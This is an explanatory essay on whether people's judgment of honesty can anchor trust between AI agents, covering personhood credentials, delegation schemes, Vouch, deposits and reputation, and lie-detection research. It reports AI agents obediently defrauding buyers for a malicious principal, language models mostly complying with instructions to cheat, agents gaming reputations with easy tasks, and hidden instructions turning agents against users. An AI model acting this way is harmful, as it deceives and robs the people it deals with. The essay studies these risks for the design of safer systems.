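# How reliable is human judgment of trustworthiness as an anchor for multi-agent AI?

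## What it means for a human to anchor trust among AI agents

In a system of AI agents, a human anchor is a person whose judgment is the starting point for trust in the agents. AI agents are programs that pursue a task over many steps with little supervision, and organisations have begun to let them deal with agents that belong to strangers. Software can check a signature or a payment on its own, but it is harder to check whether a stranger's agent is honest. Some designers therefore propose that people vouch for agents, approve them or decide between agents that disagree. The value of such a design depends in part on how well people judge honesty, which psychologists have studied for decades.

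Suppose a dental clinic leaves its purchasing to an AI agent. The agent finds 300 boxes of gloves at a good price from a selling agent it has never dealt with. The seller requires $900 in advance. A pharmacist has endorsed the listing, writing that she has bought from this seller and found it honest. The clinic's agent must decide whether to pay or look elsewhere.

Trade of this kind already happens on a small scale. In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), an experiment inside the AI company's San Francisco office, agents acting for 69 employees struck 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total, and no human approved any deal during the trading. But the people behind those agents were colleagues, who met afterwards to hand over the goods. The clinic has no such assurance, and the usual technical standards do little to help. As *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (2026) points out, Anthropic's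 Model Context Protocol connects agents to tools and Google's Agent-to-Agent protocol lets agents find and message one another, but neither establishes whether an unknown agent deserves trust.

### Agents, principals and trust

*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a study for the Australian government, defines an agent by its loop, in which a large language model (a program trained on text to produce text) plans a step, acts through its tools, observes the result and repeats. The principal is the person or organisation on whose authority the agent acts. The clinic is the buying agent's principal. The selling agent has its own principal, whom the clinic cannot see, and the pharmacist is not the principal of either agent.

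An agent owes different things to its principal and to the other side. In *Claude's Constitution* (2026), Anthropic asks its Claude models to be honest and considerate toward the other party in a negotiation without representing that party's interests. The clinic could hope for little more than this from a selling agent.

Mayer, Davis and Schoorman (1995), in *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust*, define trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party, in the expectation that they will do something that matters to the truster, whether or not the truster can monitor them. Trust in this sense requires risk. If the clinic could count the boxes before paying, its agent could buy from a seller that nobody trusts, and Mayer and colleagues would call that cooperation rather than trust. "Willingness" is an odd word for software, but Reid and colleagues use such words to describe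 patterns of behaviour, without claiming that there is a mind behind them. On that reading, the clinic's agent trusts the seller if it would send the money on the evidence it has.

A seller is trustworthy if it is able and disposed to do what the clinic relies on it to do. Whether the buyer's side trusts the seller is a separate question. A fraud succeeds when the buyer trusts a seller that isn't trustworthy. An honest newcomer may be trustworthy even though nobody trusts it enough to pay in advance.

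The clinic's owner also relies on more than one party, because her own agent relies on the pharmacist's word about a seller she will never examine. V, Sharma and colleagues (2026) describe the same chain in programming teams in *Trusting Trust in AI Software Engineering Agents*. A developer who approves a design and never rereads it keeps relying on the agent that wrote it, through every later agent that builds on the design. They also observe that the evidence a person should demand depends on how that person relies on the agent. Code that a developer reads before accepting needs less evidence behind it than the same code installed by an agent without review.

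### Ability, benevolence and integrity

Mayer and colleagues split trustworthiness into three parts. Ability is competence in a particular domain, so a selling agent may be excellent at quoting prices but bad at arranging customs papers. Benevolence is wanting to do the truster good apart from any profit, as a mentor does for a protégé. Integrity is holding to principles that the truster finds acceptable. The three can vary independently, and a perceived lack of any one can undermine trust.

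The clinic should not expect much benevolence from an agent that works for somebody else. Mayer and colleagues propose that integrity matters most early in a relationship, before the truster has learned about benevolence, and a one-off purchase never gets past that stage. The pharmacist's endorsement therefore has to carry information about ability and integrity. To vouch for the seller's ability, she must know that her orders arrived complete and on time. Vouching for its integrity requires knowing how it behaves when cheating would be profitable, which a run of small orders may never have tested. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *Intelligent AI Delegation*, note that an agent can exploit this by building a good record from only simple, low-risk tasks.

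Even an agent's ability can be hard for the person it represents to judge. In one pair of trades in Anthropic's office market, a stronger model sold a broken folding bicycle for $65, and a weaker one sold the same bicycle to the same buyer for $38. Yet participants rated the two models' deals as about equally fair on average, at 4.05 and 4.06 on a seven-point scale with a midpoint of 4.

In *Trust and Antitrust*, the philosopher Annette Baier (1986) also distinguishes trust from mere reliance. Trusting people means depending on their good will, whereas one can rely on their habits, fears or greed without assuming they have any good will. Kant's neighbours used his regular habits as a clock. If he had slept in one day, they might have been disappointed, but he would not have betrayed them. Another of her examples is closer to the clinic's position. After somebody has poisoned food in the shops,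 people still have to buy food, so they rely on the poisoner's fear of the new security guards and on the shopkeeper's concern for his profits.

Baier also treats trust as a three-place relation, in which A trusts B with some valued thing C. This is useful because we have to name C. The clinic's agent might sensibly trust the seller with $20 for a sample box but not with $900.

Much of what is called trust between agents is reliance in Baier's sense. The clinic's agent may pay because an escrow service holds the money until the gloves arrive, or because the seller would forfeit a deposit. Whether a language model can have good will is an open question, but the definition of trustworthiness above requires only a stable disposition to deliver, whatever its source. The source still affects how long the disposition lasts. A seller that delivers only because of a $1,000 deposit has a reason not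 to deliver when somebody places an order for $5,000.

### A dependable agent with a malicious principal

Suppose the selling agent's principal tells it to collect advance payments for gloves that do not exist. The agent does this exactly as its principal wants, answering promptly, keeping accurate accounts and never departing from its instructions.

Tomašev and colleagues describe a case of this type as a trustworthy agent that strictly executes malicious human instructions, and they worry about unfair damage to its reputation, by which they mean the public record of its past reliability. On the definitions above, whether the agent is trustworthy depends on who relies on it and for what. It is trustworthy to the principal, who relies on it to follow orders, but not to the clinic, which relies on it to deliver gloves for $900. The integrity test supports the same conclusion. Mayer and colleagues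 deny integrity to a party whose sole principle is profit at all costs, unless the truster accepts that principle. By the same reasoning, an agent whose sole principle is obedience at all costs lacks integrity in the eyes of a buyer whom its orders are meant to rob.

In a more difficult variant of the case, the principal has given the agent a false stock list, and nothing in the agent's instructions reveals the fraud. The agent now has no flaw of character to find. It fails the clinic on ability alone, because it cannot deliver stock that does not exist. The pharmacist could study it for a month and truthfully report that it never makes a statement its data contradict, and the clinic would still lose its money. The clinic needs to know about both the agent and its principal, and an endorsement of the agent does not cover the principal.

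Tomašev and colleagues propose that agents question suspicious requests and refuse them where appropriate, and that market audits distinguish an agent's failures from a principal's malice. How much protection refusals give is partly an empirical question. In *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025) had people instruct machine agents in tasks where cheating paid. People requested cheating more often when they could do so without telling the machine exactly what to do. According to the Max Planck Society's *Artificial Intelligence promotes dishonesty*, a summary of the same experiments, over 80 per cent of people cheated when they only had to set the machine a goal.

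Köbis and colleagues found that language models mostly complied with fully unethical instructions, and were far more likely to do so than human agents. Explicit prohibitions written for the task reduced this compliance but usually did not eliminate it. The models tested were GPT-4, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.3, all well behind those of late 2026, so the rates may not apply to newer models. But with any model, the more obedient the agent is, the more the buyer's safety depends on the principal's honesty.

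### Vouchers, arbiters and what they supply

The pharmacist is a voucher, a person who endorses an agent to others. A person can also anchor trust as an arbiter, who decides which of several disagreeing agents to believe. Suppose a price-comparison agent reports that the seller missed two deliveries last month, and the selling agent denies it. If the clinic's owner decides which agent to believe, she is the arbiter. In either role, a person's word stands in for something the software could not check. That word may supply any of three things that are easily confused: proof that a person exists, someone to hold accountable, or a judgment of character.

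Proof that a unique person is behind an agent matters because software can create new identities very easily. One seller can register a hundred agents and have ninety-nine of them praise the hundredth. This is a Sybil attack, in which someone gains influence in a network by creating many false identities. Reid and colleagues cite security researchers who looked at Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, and could establish only around 17,000 human principals behind more than 1.5 million agents, or nearly 90 agents per person. If each person can hold only one root credential, and every agent must link back to one, the clinic's agent can count people instead of accounts. The credential doesn't necessarily identify its holder, and it doesn't show whether the holder is honest, so a swindler can have one too.

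Answerability means being identifiable and liable to lose something if the agent one backs does harm. A trade insurer, for example, might promise to refund any buyer whom this seller cheats, up to $1,000. The clinic would then be covered, even though the insurer has never examined the agent and has no opinion of its character. The insurer is a company, so its promise would not show that any particular human stands behind the seller, and it might back ten thousand other agents on the same terms. Reid and colleagues hold that each agent should have an identifiable and answerable party responsible for it. They explain that the agent cannot fill this role itself because its identity is transient, which leaves no lasting party to dismiss or hold liable.

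A judgment of character can also exist without the other two. Suppose the pharmacist has placed fifty orders with a seller, who once returned an overpayment it could have kept, and she posts her opinion of the seller under a pseudonym. Her judgment may be excellent, but the clinic's agent can't tell her post from a fabricated one. Nothing in the post shows that she is a real person or that she isn't the seller, and she loses nothing if she is wrong. Sound judgment often needs either a verified identity or a penalty for error before a stranger can use it, which may be why people so readily take a verified name as evidence of good character.

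Even formal credentials leave such gaps. *Provable Authority* (2026), which proposes a protocol for checking who has authorised an agent to do what, warns that an agent with a legitimate identity can still exceed its permitted scope, and that compromised software can misuse a valid delegation.

A buyer can check personhood and answerability through records such as a register, a contract or a deposit, without asking whether the person vouching is a good judge of others. The value of a character judgment, by contrast, depends entirely on the judge's accuracy.

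### Measuring a judge

Suppose the pharmacist reads 100 messages from selling agents, 20 of which are lies, and marks each message as a lie or as honest.

| | She calls it a lie | She calls it honest | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lies | 12 | 8 | 20 |
| Truths | 24 | 56 | 80 |
| Total | 36 | 64 | 100 |

The base rate is the share of messages that are lies, here 20 per cent. Her hit rate is the share of lies she calls lies, 12 out of 20, or 60 per cent. Her false-alarm rate is the share of truths she calls lies, 24 out of 80, or 30 per cent.

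She is right 68 times in 100, but a judge who called every message honest without reading any would be right 80 times. The percentage of correct answers combines skill, the base rate of honest messages and the judge's leaning toward one answer. A judge who calls more messages honest than the evidence warrants has a truth bias. The hit rate alone doesn't isolate skill either, because a judge can catch every lie by calling every message a lie.

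The measure d′ (d-prime) separates skill from leaning. It assumes that each message leaves the judge with a stronger or weaker impression of falsehood, and that the impressions from lies and from truths form two overlapping bell curves of equal width. The judge answers "lie" whenever the impression passes some cutoff. The distance between the centres of the two curves, in standard deviations, is d′:

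d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

Here z converts a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve. For the pharmacist, z(0.60) is 0.253 and z(0.30) is −0.524, so d′ is about 0.78. If she became more lenient and called only 10 per cent of truths lies, her hit rate would fall to about 31 per cent but her d′ would not change. A judge with a d′ of 0 performs at chance, calling lies and truths "lie" equally often. A judge with no bias towards either answer gets about 69 per cent of answers right with a d′ of 1, and about 84 per cent with a d′ of 2.

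How far a listener can rely on a verdict depends on the base rate as well as on the judge. Of the 64 messages the pharmacist called honest, 8 were lies, or one in eight, compared with one in five among all 100 messages. If half of the 100 messages were lies and her two rates stayed the same, she would call 55 messages honest, and 20 of those would be lies, more than one in three. The same arithmetic applies to whole agents, with the share of untrustworthy sellers as the base rate and an endorsement as the verdict "honest".

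## Proposals that give humans this role, and the argument behind them

Since 2024, researchers, companies and programmers have published several designs that put a person at the start of a chain of trust. Most certify that a person exists or that a person authorised an agent. A signature can establish either fact even if that person has poor judgment. Of the five designs described here, only a tool called Vouch relies on one person's opinion of another party, in this case a human programmer.

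### Certifying that a person exists

*Personhood credentials* (Adler, Hitzig and colleagues, 2024) proposes a digital credential that shows its holder is a real person and reveals nothing else. An issuer, such as a government, enrols the person and checks that it has not already given them a credential. Enrolment normally requires a physical step, such as appearing in person or producing a passport. The holder can then use a zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic method that proves a statement without revealing the data behind it, to show a website that they have a valid credential. The holder has a different pseudonym on each website, so the websites and the issuer cannot use the credential to trace the holder's activity, even if they pool their records.

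The design relies on AI systems being unable to pass as a person offline or break the best cryptography, which Adler and colleagues believed was the case in August 2024. It also relies on credentials being scarce. Each issuer gives a person at most one, and since the paper favours several issuers, one person might hold a handful but not thousands.

Adler and colleagues illustrate how this would apply to agents with an imagined marketplace called TradeHub, where users' AI assistants post listings, negotiate and arrange meetings. A new kind of fraud appears, in which assistants openly present themselves as AI but claim to represent users who may not exist. TradeHub then accepts personhood credentials, so users can show that a real person is behind their assistant. In the story, users can now "filter out unreliable AI assistants" and prove that their own assistant is trustworthy.

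The credential alone does not support that last step, since swindlers can hold one too. Adler and colleagues add two mechanisms to support it. First, a principal who fails to deal with harm done by a verified agent may temporarily lose the ability to verify agents on that site. The second mechanism comes from the economics of disclosure. If honest principals can easily prove that they are honest, they will do so, and everyone else can infer that those who offer no proof are dishonest. But this inference works only when the proof separates honest people from dishonest ones. A swindler whom no site has yet suspended can verify his agent as easily as the pharmacist can verify hers.

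Suspension does make fraud harder to repeat. A site can also recognise that many agents share one principal without learning who the principal is. Adler and colleagues give the example of a buyer who invents several bidders to make low offers, hoping that the seller will lose confidence in the price. Linking the bidders to one credential would expose the trick. Neither measure helps the first victim of an ordinary fraud. Adler and colleagues concede that somebody could give an AI agent a single verified dating profile and use it to deceive people, and they claim only that one profile does less damage than many.

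World, the iris-scanning company formerly called Worldcoin, has built a working system along these lines. Snow (2026), in *Sam Altman's human verification company is now building for AI agents*, reported the launch of its AgentKit on 17 March 2026. A person with a World ID, the company's proof-of-human credential, can delegate it cryptographically to an agent. According to The Defiant's *World Launches AgentKit to Let AI Agents Carry Proof of Human Backing*, World calls such an agent a "human-backed agent", and the toolkit works with x402, a payment protocol for agents that Coinbase and Cloudflare developed.

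AgentLair (2026), an email service for agents, describes the exchange from the receiving side. The agent attaches a signed proof to its request. AgentLair's server checks the signature and looks up the agent's digital wallet in a registry called AgentBook, which links the wallet to an anonymous number for one human. This confirms that a unique person authorised the agent without identifying that person. After the ordinary allowance runs out, AgentLair gives a human-backed agent three extra free emails, while other agents pay about one cent for each extra email. Human backing is therefore worth about three cents. AgentLair uses it to ration free emails, which doesn't require knowing whether the person is honest.

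World later extended AgentKit from developers to individuals. Unchained's *World expands AgentKit as it bids to verify the humans* describes how users connect a World ID to a supported agent, such as Claude Code or Codex, through an interface that generates a key for the agent. By October 2026, World was also offering agent verification to banks, Singal (2026) reports in *World brings biometric proof of human to banking and AI agents*. The full proof of human still required a visit to an Orb, World's scanning device, according to EconoTimes' *World Opens Its Identity App for Downloads in More Than 150 Countries* (2026).

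World claims more for its product than the mechanism provides. In Axios' *Sam Altman's "proof of human" company pushes into mainstream services* (2026), product chief Tiago Sada says, "When anything can be fake, you don't know who and what to trust." A World ID addresses the fakery but doesn't establish who or what is trustworthy.

### Certifying what a person authorised

A real person may be behind the selling agent but never have authorized it to sell gloves. To address this problem, *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025) proposes a scheme that lets an outside party verify that it is dealing with an AI agent, that the agent acts for a specific human user, and that the user gave it the permissions it needs.

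The user issues a signed credential that identifies the agent, lists what it may do and in which contexts, and links it to the user's own digital identity. That identity might be an email account, a company login or something stronger, such as a personhood credential. The scheme extends OAuth 2.0 and OpenID Connect, existing standards that people use, for example, to let an app read their calendar. In South and colleagues' example of an agent that books flights, authenticated delegation lets the user authorise purchases on particular booking sites, which store the card securely and enforce a spending limit. Without it, the user could paste a credit card number into the agent's instructions, but would have to rely on the agent to keep to the budget.

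The credential can also describe what the agent can and cannot do. In another of their examples, a doctor's agent can read text but cannot process video. It logs in to a telemedicine portal with ordinary credentials, so the portal treats it as able to use everything in the patient's file, including a specialist's video assessment. The agent makes a diagnosis from the text alone, and the doctor overlooks its standard caveat. If the credential had stated the agent's limits, the portal could have requested that a human review the video.

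South and colleagues are less convincing on integrity. In their example of a hospital's agent and an insurer's agent processing a claim together, they write that mutual authentication lets agents trust each other's intentions as well as their capabilities and authority. Authentication would stop an outsider from impersonating the hospital, but it would not stop the real hospital from authorising its agent to bill for treatment that nobody received. The same limit applies to newer industry standards. The Decentralized Identity Foundation's *Why We Brought KYA-OS (formerly MCP-I) to DIF* introduces a specification for agent identity. When an agent arrives, a service must establish which agent it is, who sent it, and whether that person authorised what it is trying to do, but a fraudulent glove seller could answer all three questions truthfully.

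*The Human Root of Trust* (2026), a white paper released into the public domain in February, combines proof of a person with proof of authority and adds a record of what the agent did. Its slogan is "Every agent must trace to a human." The paper lists three ways accountability fails. Some agents have no accountable human. Others have only a username or a software key, which a thief can steal. Still others have a verified human but leave no auditable trail.

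The proposed remedy has a layer for each part of the chain. First, a biometric check establishes that the principal is a unique human. A security chip in the principal's device then holds a cryptographic key that never leaves the hardware, so an approval signed with the key can be traced to the device. Finally, a policy layer checks each of the agent's actions against what the principal authorised, blocks any that were not authorised, and signs a receipt for the rest. The receipt records what happened, when, under what authority and on behalf of which principal.

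The white paper offers two ways to build this and says both give the same guarantee, but each has a gap. The "open path" proves that a unique human exists without revealing who it is. However, the receipts are meant for use in legal proceedings, and Adler and colleagues point out that suing a principal requires identifying them, which a personhood credential alone does not allow. Somebody would need the power to unmask the person, and the white paper does not specify who. The "hardware-native path" uses the face and fingerprint readers already in phones. These readers can check whether someone matches a face or fingerprint enrolled on that phone, but not whether the same person has enrolled on other phones, so this path does not give the global uniqueness that the first layer requires.

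A later proposal closes the first gap by giving up anonymity. *Verified Human Root* (2026), a draft specification from August, ties a chain of delegation to an identified natural person or a quorum of several. An auditor could trace any recorded action to that person without receiving their biometric data.

### Asking for a judgment

Open-source software projects let strangers propose changes to their code. For over twenty years, the programmer Mitchell Hashimoto relied on effort as a filter, because few people would take the trouble to understand a codebase and write a change unless they were reasonably competent. AI tools removed that filter by making it trivial to produce plausible but very poor code. In response, Hashimoto released *Vouch* in February 2026.

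A project that uses Vouch keeps a plain text list of user names. A maintainer (one of the people who run the project) adds a newcomer by writing "vouch" and the person's user name in a comment. When somebody submits a change, Vouch checks the list and can automatically close the submission if the author isn't on it. Maintainers can also denounce a user, with a reason such as "Submitted AI slop".

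Unlike the other designs, Vouch requires one person to assess another. Each project decides how its maintainers should do this. Willison (2026) quotes Hashimoto's explanation: "I'm not the value police for the world." One maintainer might vouch for a contributor after reading ten careful patches, and another after a single pleasant exchange, and either vouch can appear on the list as only a user name. The documentation describes no penalty for a maintainer who chooses badly. Vouch also does little to assess AI agents themselves. A maintainer vouches for a person, who may or may not check what their AI tools produce, and the automatic check lets recognised bot accounts through without a vouch.

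| Proposal | What the person does | Proof of a person | Answerability | Judgment of character |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personhood credentials | Enrols with an issuer | Yes | Limited: a site can suspend the holder | No |
| Authenticated delegation | Signs a limited grant of authority | Only with a separate identity check | Yes, if the linked identity leads to a reachable person | No |
| AgentKit | Verifies at an Orb and delegates a World ID | Yes | Limited: a site can count uses per person | No |
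| Human Root of Trust | Passes a biometric check and authorises actions from a device | Yes, though uniqueness depends on the method | Yes, if somebody can identify the person | No |
| Vouch | Names contributors they trust | No | None built in | Yes |

### The argument for relying on human judgment

None of the first four designs needs a good judge of character, but a voucher or an arbiter has to be one. So does the human judge in AI safety proposals where two AI systems debate a question. The case for relying on such people's opinions has five premises:

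1. Agents cannot establish trust among themselves without an outside source.
2. People can tell trustworthy parties from untrustworthy ones.
3. This skill carries over to AI agents.
4. Agents cannot cheaply produce the signs that people respond to.
5. The judgment survives volume and transmission, so that it stays accurate when one person judges many agents and when others pass the verdict on.

If all five premises hold, human judgment is a sound starting point for deriving trust in agents. The first premise establishes that human judgment is needed; if it is false, human opinions might still be useful, but a designer could choose another starting point. The other four establish that these opinions are still informative when they reach a stranger, and a serious failure in any of them would undermine the argument.

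Premise 2 means that a typical judge's d′ is well above zero, but premise 3 does not follow from it. The pharmacist may have learned to assess suppliers over years of seeing how people handled a late delivery or a billing error in her favour. But a selling agent may handle every such case politely because its developers trained it to, and its next version may behave differently.

Even if the pharmacist had learned which signs are associated with honest agents, premise 4 would still be in doubt, because sellers who know what she looks for can build agents that display it. Vouch exists because one such sign, a plausible patch, no longer shows that its author put in some effort. Adler and colleagues identify two trends that threaten other signs: AI output is becoming harder to distinguish from a person's and cheaper to produce in bulk.

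The volume in premise 5 is a problem because attention is limited. The pharmacist could examine one seller closely, but not a thousand in an afternoon. Transmission is a different problem, and Vouch allows it by design, because one project can read another's list and trust the people on it. *A reputation index from mitchellh's Vouch trust files*, by a programmer who posts as rosslazer, goes a step further. His software collects the lists from across the code-hosting site GitHub and computes a score for each user, giving more weight to vouches from projects that many people have starred. He plans to let other projects approve contributors automatically based on these scores. One maintainer's opinion of a few patches could then help to admit their author to projects whose maintainers have met neither person. Stars measure a project's popularity, which may have little to do with how carefully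 its maintainers vouch.

### Other sources of trust between agents

Premise 1 has well-developed alternatives. *Inter-Agent Trust Models* (Hu and Rong, 2025) compares six bases for trust in the protocols that agents use to deal with one another. The simplest is a claim, an agent's description of itself, and nothing stops the agent from lying. Another is a brief, a signed credential or endorsement. A brief is only as reliable as its issuer, so it depends on the outside source that premise 1 calls for. The other four are proof, stake, reputation and constraint, and each could let the clinic's agent deal with the seller without relying on anyone's opinion of the seller's character.

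With proof, an agent supplies evidence that software can check instead of promises. This might be a tamper-evident log of its actions, a zero-knowledge proof that it carried out a computation correctly, or an attestation from secure hardware showing which program it is running. The buyer then does not need to know about the agent's past. But somebody has to specify the task precisely enough for a machine to verify it, and the process can require a lot of computation. Hu and Rong judge that proof works well against false results but does not directly address an agent with bad goals. For the clinic, a proof could show that the selling agent read its stock list correctly, but not that the gloves on the list are in the warehouse.

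Under a stake system, the seller deposits money that it forfeits if it cheats. This can deter a seller of any character if the deposit is large enough and somebody can detect the fraud. Suppose a dishonest seller can keep the clinic's $900, and buyers prove half of all frauds. A deposit of $1,000 then costs the seller $500 per fraud on average, so cheating still pays. Ignoring future trade, the deposit would have to exceed $1,800 for fraud to lose money on average. Hu and Rong add that large deposits may favour wealthy agents. Somebody also has to decide whether the gloves arrived. A courier's scan may settle it, but if the clinic says the box was full of rags, the system may still need an arbiter.

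Reputation systems collect ratings from past dealings, and agents can already use them. *Agent Registration*, from the documentation for the blockchain network Base, describes a registry of trust signals that agents can query before they interact. Ratings can filter out agents that repeatedly perform badly, but a newcomer has none, and sellers can collude or invent customers. Hu and Rong cite earlier work by Friedman and Resnick, who found that even an ideal reputation system needs plentiful honest feedback and identities that are hard to fake. An attacker can also turn a language-model agent with a good record against its users by hiding instructions in text the agent reads.

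Constraint limits the harm an agent can do, whatever its intentions. The clinic could bar its buying agent from paying any unfamiliar seller more than $50 in advance. Hu and Rong describe constraint as a substitute for trust rather than a measure of it. But the clinic would lose the good offer on 300 boxes if an honest seller insisted on $900 up front.

Hu and Rong conclude that no single mechanism is enough. They recommend proof and stake for actions with serious consequences, credentials for identity and discovery, and reputation as a supplement. Their comparison is conceptual and does not measure how often each mechanism fails in use, but it shows that premise 1 is true only in a weak sense. Each mechanism relies on something outside the conversation between the agents, such as secure hardware, a deposit, a record of deliveries or a limit set by the buyer. Stake and reputation also work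 badly when new identities are easy to create, which is a good reason to want personhood credentials, but neither those credentials nor the other mechanisms require a human opinion about character.

For a routine purchase like the clinic's, a deposit and a delivery record could provide most of the assurance needed. The case for human judgment is stronger where nobody can specify success in advance or where the results take years to appear. If the clinic's owner wanted an agent to advise her on a pension, for example, she could not wait thirty years for proof that the advice was honest, and few advisers would leave a deposit for that long. She would need another reason to trust the agent, and an experienced person's opinion of it might be one, if premises 2 to 5 hold.

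### Answerability without good judgment

Even if people judged agents no better than chance, a defender of a human anchor could still argue that people can be held accountable. *The Human Root of Trust* relies almost entirely on this argument. The white paper calls accountability the precondition for trust, and its central complaint is that nobody knows which human is accountable for what an agent does. Unlike an agent, a person persists, owns property and can appear in court. If every agent can be traced to a person, a victim has somebody to pursue, and that person has a reason to supervise the agent.

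The first of those benefits requires little or no skill at judging character. A guarantor could promise to refund the clinic's $900 if the seller cheats, even if she cannot tell honest sellers from frauds (a d′ of zero). If she knows that 2 in 100 sellers are frauds, her average cost is $18 per order, so she can charge $25 and expect to refund every victim and still make money. Her inability to spot frauds would lose her money if the guarantee attracted enough dishonest sellers. If the share of frauds rose to 5 in 100, her average cost would be $45, and she would lose an average of $20 per order.

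The second benefit depends on whether people would actually suffer the loss and whether the threat of it makes them more careful, which is an empirical question. A swindler who plans to cheat once and leave has little reason to fear a suspension from TradeHub. A lawsuit is a stronger threat, but only if the victim can identify the principal and a court can enforce a judgment against them.

The fallback argument does not clearly favour humans over companies. *The Human Root of Trust* requires the principal to be a single human being and "not a company". This makes some sense, because the owners of a shell company can withdraw its money before a buyer sues. But a person may be no better able to pay. If an agent takes $900 from each of ten clinics and its principal has only $2,000, the clinics will be $7,000 short even if they can trace every order to a verified human.

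## How accurately people tell lies from truth

Premise 2 of the argument for human judgment is that people can tell trustworthy parties from untrustworthy ones. Honesty is only part of trustworthiness, but it is the part psychologists have measured most thoroughly. In hundreds of experiments, some people lied or told the truth while others tried to tell which they were doing.

### The size of the skill

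*Accuracy of Deception Judgments* (Bond and DePaulo, 2006) combined 206 documents on such experiments, with 24,483 judges in total. In a typical study, 41 judges each assessed 16 messages from 16 strangers. Each message lasted about 52 seconds, and half were lies. The judges, usually college students, had no training, equipment or way to check what they heard.

On average, people classified 54 per cent of messages correctly, while guessing would get 50 per cent right. They recognised 47 per cent of the lies and 61 per cent of the truths. Results varied little from study to study. Among 292 groups of judges, fewer than one in seven averaged above 60 per cent, and the best group reached 73 per cent. The extreme scores came mostly from small studies, as we would expect if they were due to luck. In the largest study, 161 judges made 10,304 judgments and got 54.3 per cent right.

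These figures give a hit rate of 47 per cent and a false-alarm rate of 39 per cent (100 minus 61), which are enough to calculate d′:

d′ = z(0.47) − z(0.39) = −0.075 − (−0.279) ≈ 0.20

Bond and DePaulo calculated d′ separately for each of 207 groups and got a mean of 0.24 and a median of 0.22, so averaging the rates first gives a slightly low figure. By either method, d′ is about a quarter to a third of the 0.78 assumed earlier for the pharmacist. With a d′ of 0.20, the impressions made by lies and by truths overlap by about 92 per cent. Premise 2 needs a d′ well above zero, which people don't achieve when judging a short message from a stranger.

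The same paper also reports a more favourable result, an effect size of about 0.40, which is larger than about 60 per cent of the effects that social psychologists study. The two results are compatible because the effect size compares people's advantage over guessing with the spread of scores among judges. Since judges differ little, even a small advantage is large by comparison. The effect size is good evidence that people on average do better than chance, but it doesn't make any single judgment reliable.

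### Professionals, gifted individuals and training

Bond and DePaulo found no discernible difference in accuracy between professionals and laypeople in 19 studies where both groups judged the same messages. The professionals included police officers, judges, psychiatrists and auditors. Across the literature as a whole, professionals were slightly less likely to believe people, and they averaged less than 55 per cent correct.

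People also seem to differ very little in their ability to detect lies. Hartwig and Bond (2011), in *Why Do Lie-Catchers Fail?*, cite a second meta-analysis by Bond and DePaulo, from 2008, for this finding. *Deception Detection Expertise* (2008), by Gary Bond, not the Charles Bond of the meta-analyses, reports possible exceptions. He showed students and law enforcement staff videotaped statements by paroled felons, and identified two experts, both correctional officers, who were over 80 per cent accurate in their first assessment.

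High scores are hard to interpret when many people take a test. On a test of ten messages, about 9 in 100 judges with a true accuracy of 54 per cent would score 80 per cent or more by luck. Gary Bond guarded against lucky scores by assessing his experts twice, with four tests. Even if both officers were really skilled, anyone recruiting people to vouch would need a way to find such people, and their job titles would be a poor guide.

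Training makes people somewhat better at telling lies from truth, with trained judges outperforming untrained ones by about a third of a standard deviation across 30 controlled studies. They improved at catching lies but hardly at recognising truths. Courses on the content of statements, such as how much detail a true account contains, helped more than courses on body language. But part of the gain may have little to do with what the courses teach. Hartwig and Bond describe an experiment in which bogus training, in cues unrelated to lying, also improved accuracy slightly, possibly because it made the judges try harder.

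### What seeing and meeting the speaker adds

Bond and DePaulo also compared judges' accuracy across different media. Judges were right 50.5 per cent of the time when they saw silent video, 53.0 per cent when they only heard the speaker, and 54.0 per cent when they saw and heard the speaker. Judges who read transcripts did about as well as those who had sound, with or without video, and clearly better than those who had only video. The little information that judges use is therefore mostly in the words and the voice. A pharmacist who only reads a seller's messages can judge the seller's honesty almost as accurately as one who also sees the seller's face.

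People who judged their own conversation partner called 65 per cent of messages honest, compared with 56 per cent for onlookers judging somebody else's conversation. In controlled experiments the two groups did not differ significantly in accuracy, so the people in the conversation became more trusting without getting better at telling lies from truth. Some earlier exposure to the speaker did raise accuracy, from 52.3 to 55.9 per cent. That gain is real, but far too small for someone who vouches for a seller because they have "got to know" them.

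### Truth bias and the default to belief

In these experiments judges called about 56 per cent of messages honest, though only half were. This truth bias explains why they did better on truths than on lies. Bond and DePaulo suspect that the bias is stronger outside the laboratory, because experimenters make judges consider whether each message is a lie. In daily life people accept much of what they hear without considering whether it is true.

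The communication researcher Timothy Levine has built a theory on this observation. In *Truth Default Theory (TDT)*, he explains that people believe others unless something triggers suspicion, and until then they do not even consider that they might be hearing a lie. He first noticed how strong this tendency is as a graduate student, in an experiment that tried to make people suspicious. Even the most suspicious group leaned toward belief. He initially attributed this to lazy thinking but now considers it useful, because communication could not function without it and most people are honest most of the time.

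The theory applies differently to the two roles a human anchor can take. An arbiter starts with a trigger because two agents have contradicted each other, but a voucher may not have one. If the pharmacist's orders all arrived without incident, she may never have asked herself whether the seller was honest, and her endorsement would then mean only that nothing had made her wonder.

To explain why accuracy is so consistently just above chance, Levine proposes in *Deception and Deception Detection* that a small share of people are very bad liars who usually give themselves away, while everybody else lies well enough to pass. This would take few bad liars. Suppose judges always catch the transparent liars and call 39 per cent of all other messages lies, whether or not they are. If 13 liars in 100 are transparent, judges catch those 13 plus 39 per cent of the other 87, which makes about 47, the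 hit rate Bond and DePaulo found. On this account, judges have no skill at detecting the other liars, including careful swindlers.

### Accuracy depends on how many messages are lies

Because people do better on truths than on lies, their overall score changes with the mix. Hee Sun Park and Levine put this into a formula, now called the Park–Levine model:

accuracy = (accuracy on truths × share of truths) + (accuracy on lies × share of lies)

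Bond and DePaulo found that people correctly judged 61 per cent of truths and 47 per cent of lies. If half the messages are lies, these rates give an overall accuracy of 0.61 × 0.5 + 0.47 × 0.5, or 54 per cent. If 95 per cent of messages are honest, accuracy rises to 0.61 × 0.95 + 0.47 × 0.05, or about 60 per cent. The rise comes only from the change in mix, and someone who answered "honest" every time would score 95 per cent on the second mix.

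Suppose the pharmacist reads 1,000 messages from this second mix, 50 of them lies. At the average rates, she would catch 23 or 24 of the lies and wrongly accuse about 370 honest senders, so about 6 per cent of her accusations would be correct. A clinic that acted on her accusations would turn away more than a third of its honest suppliers and miss over half of the lies.

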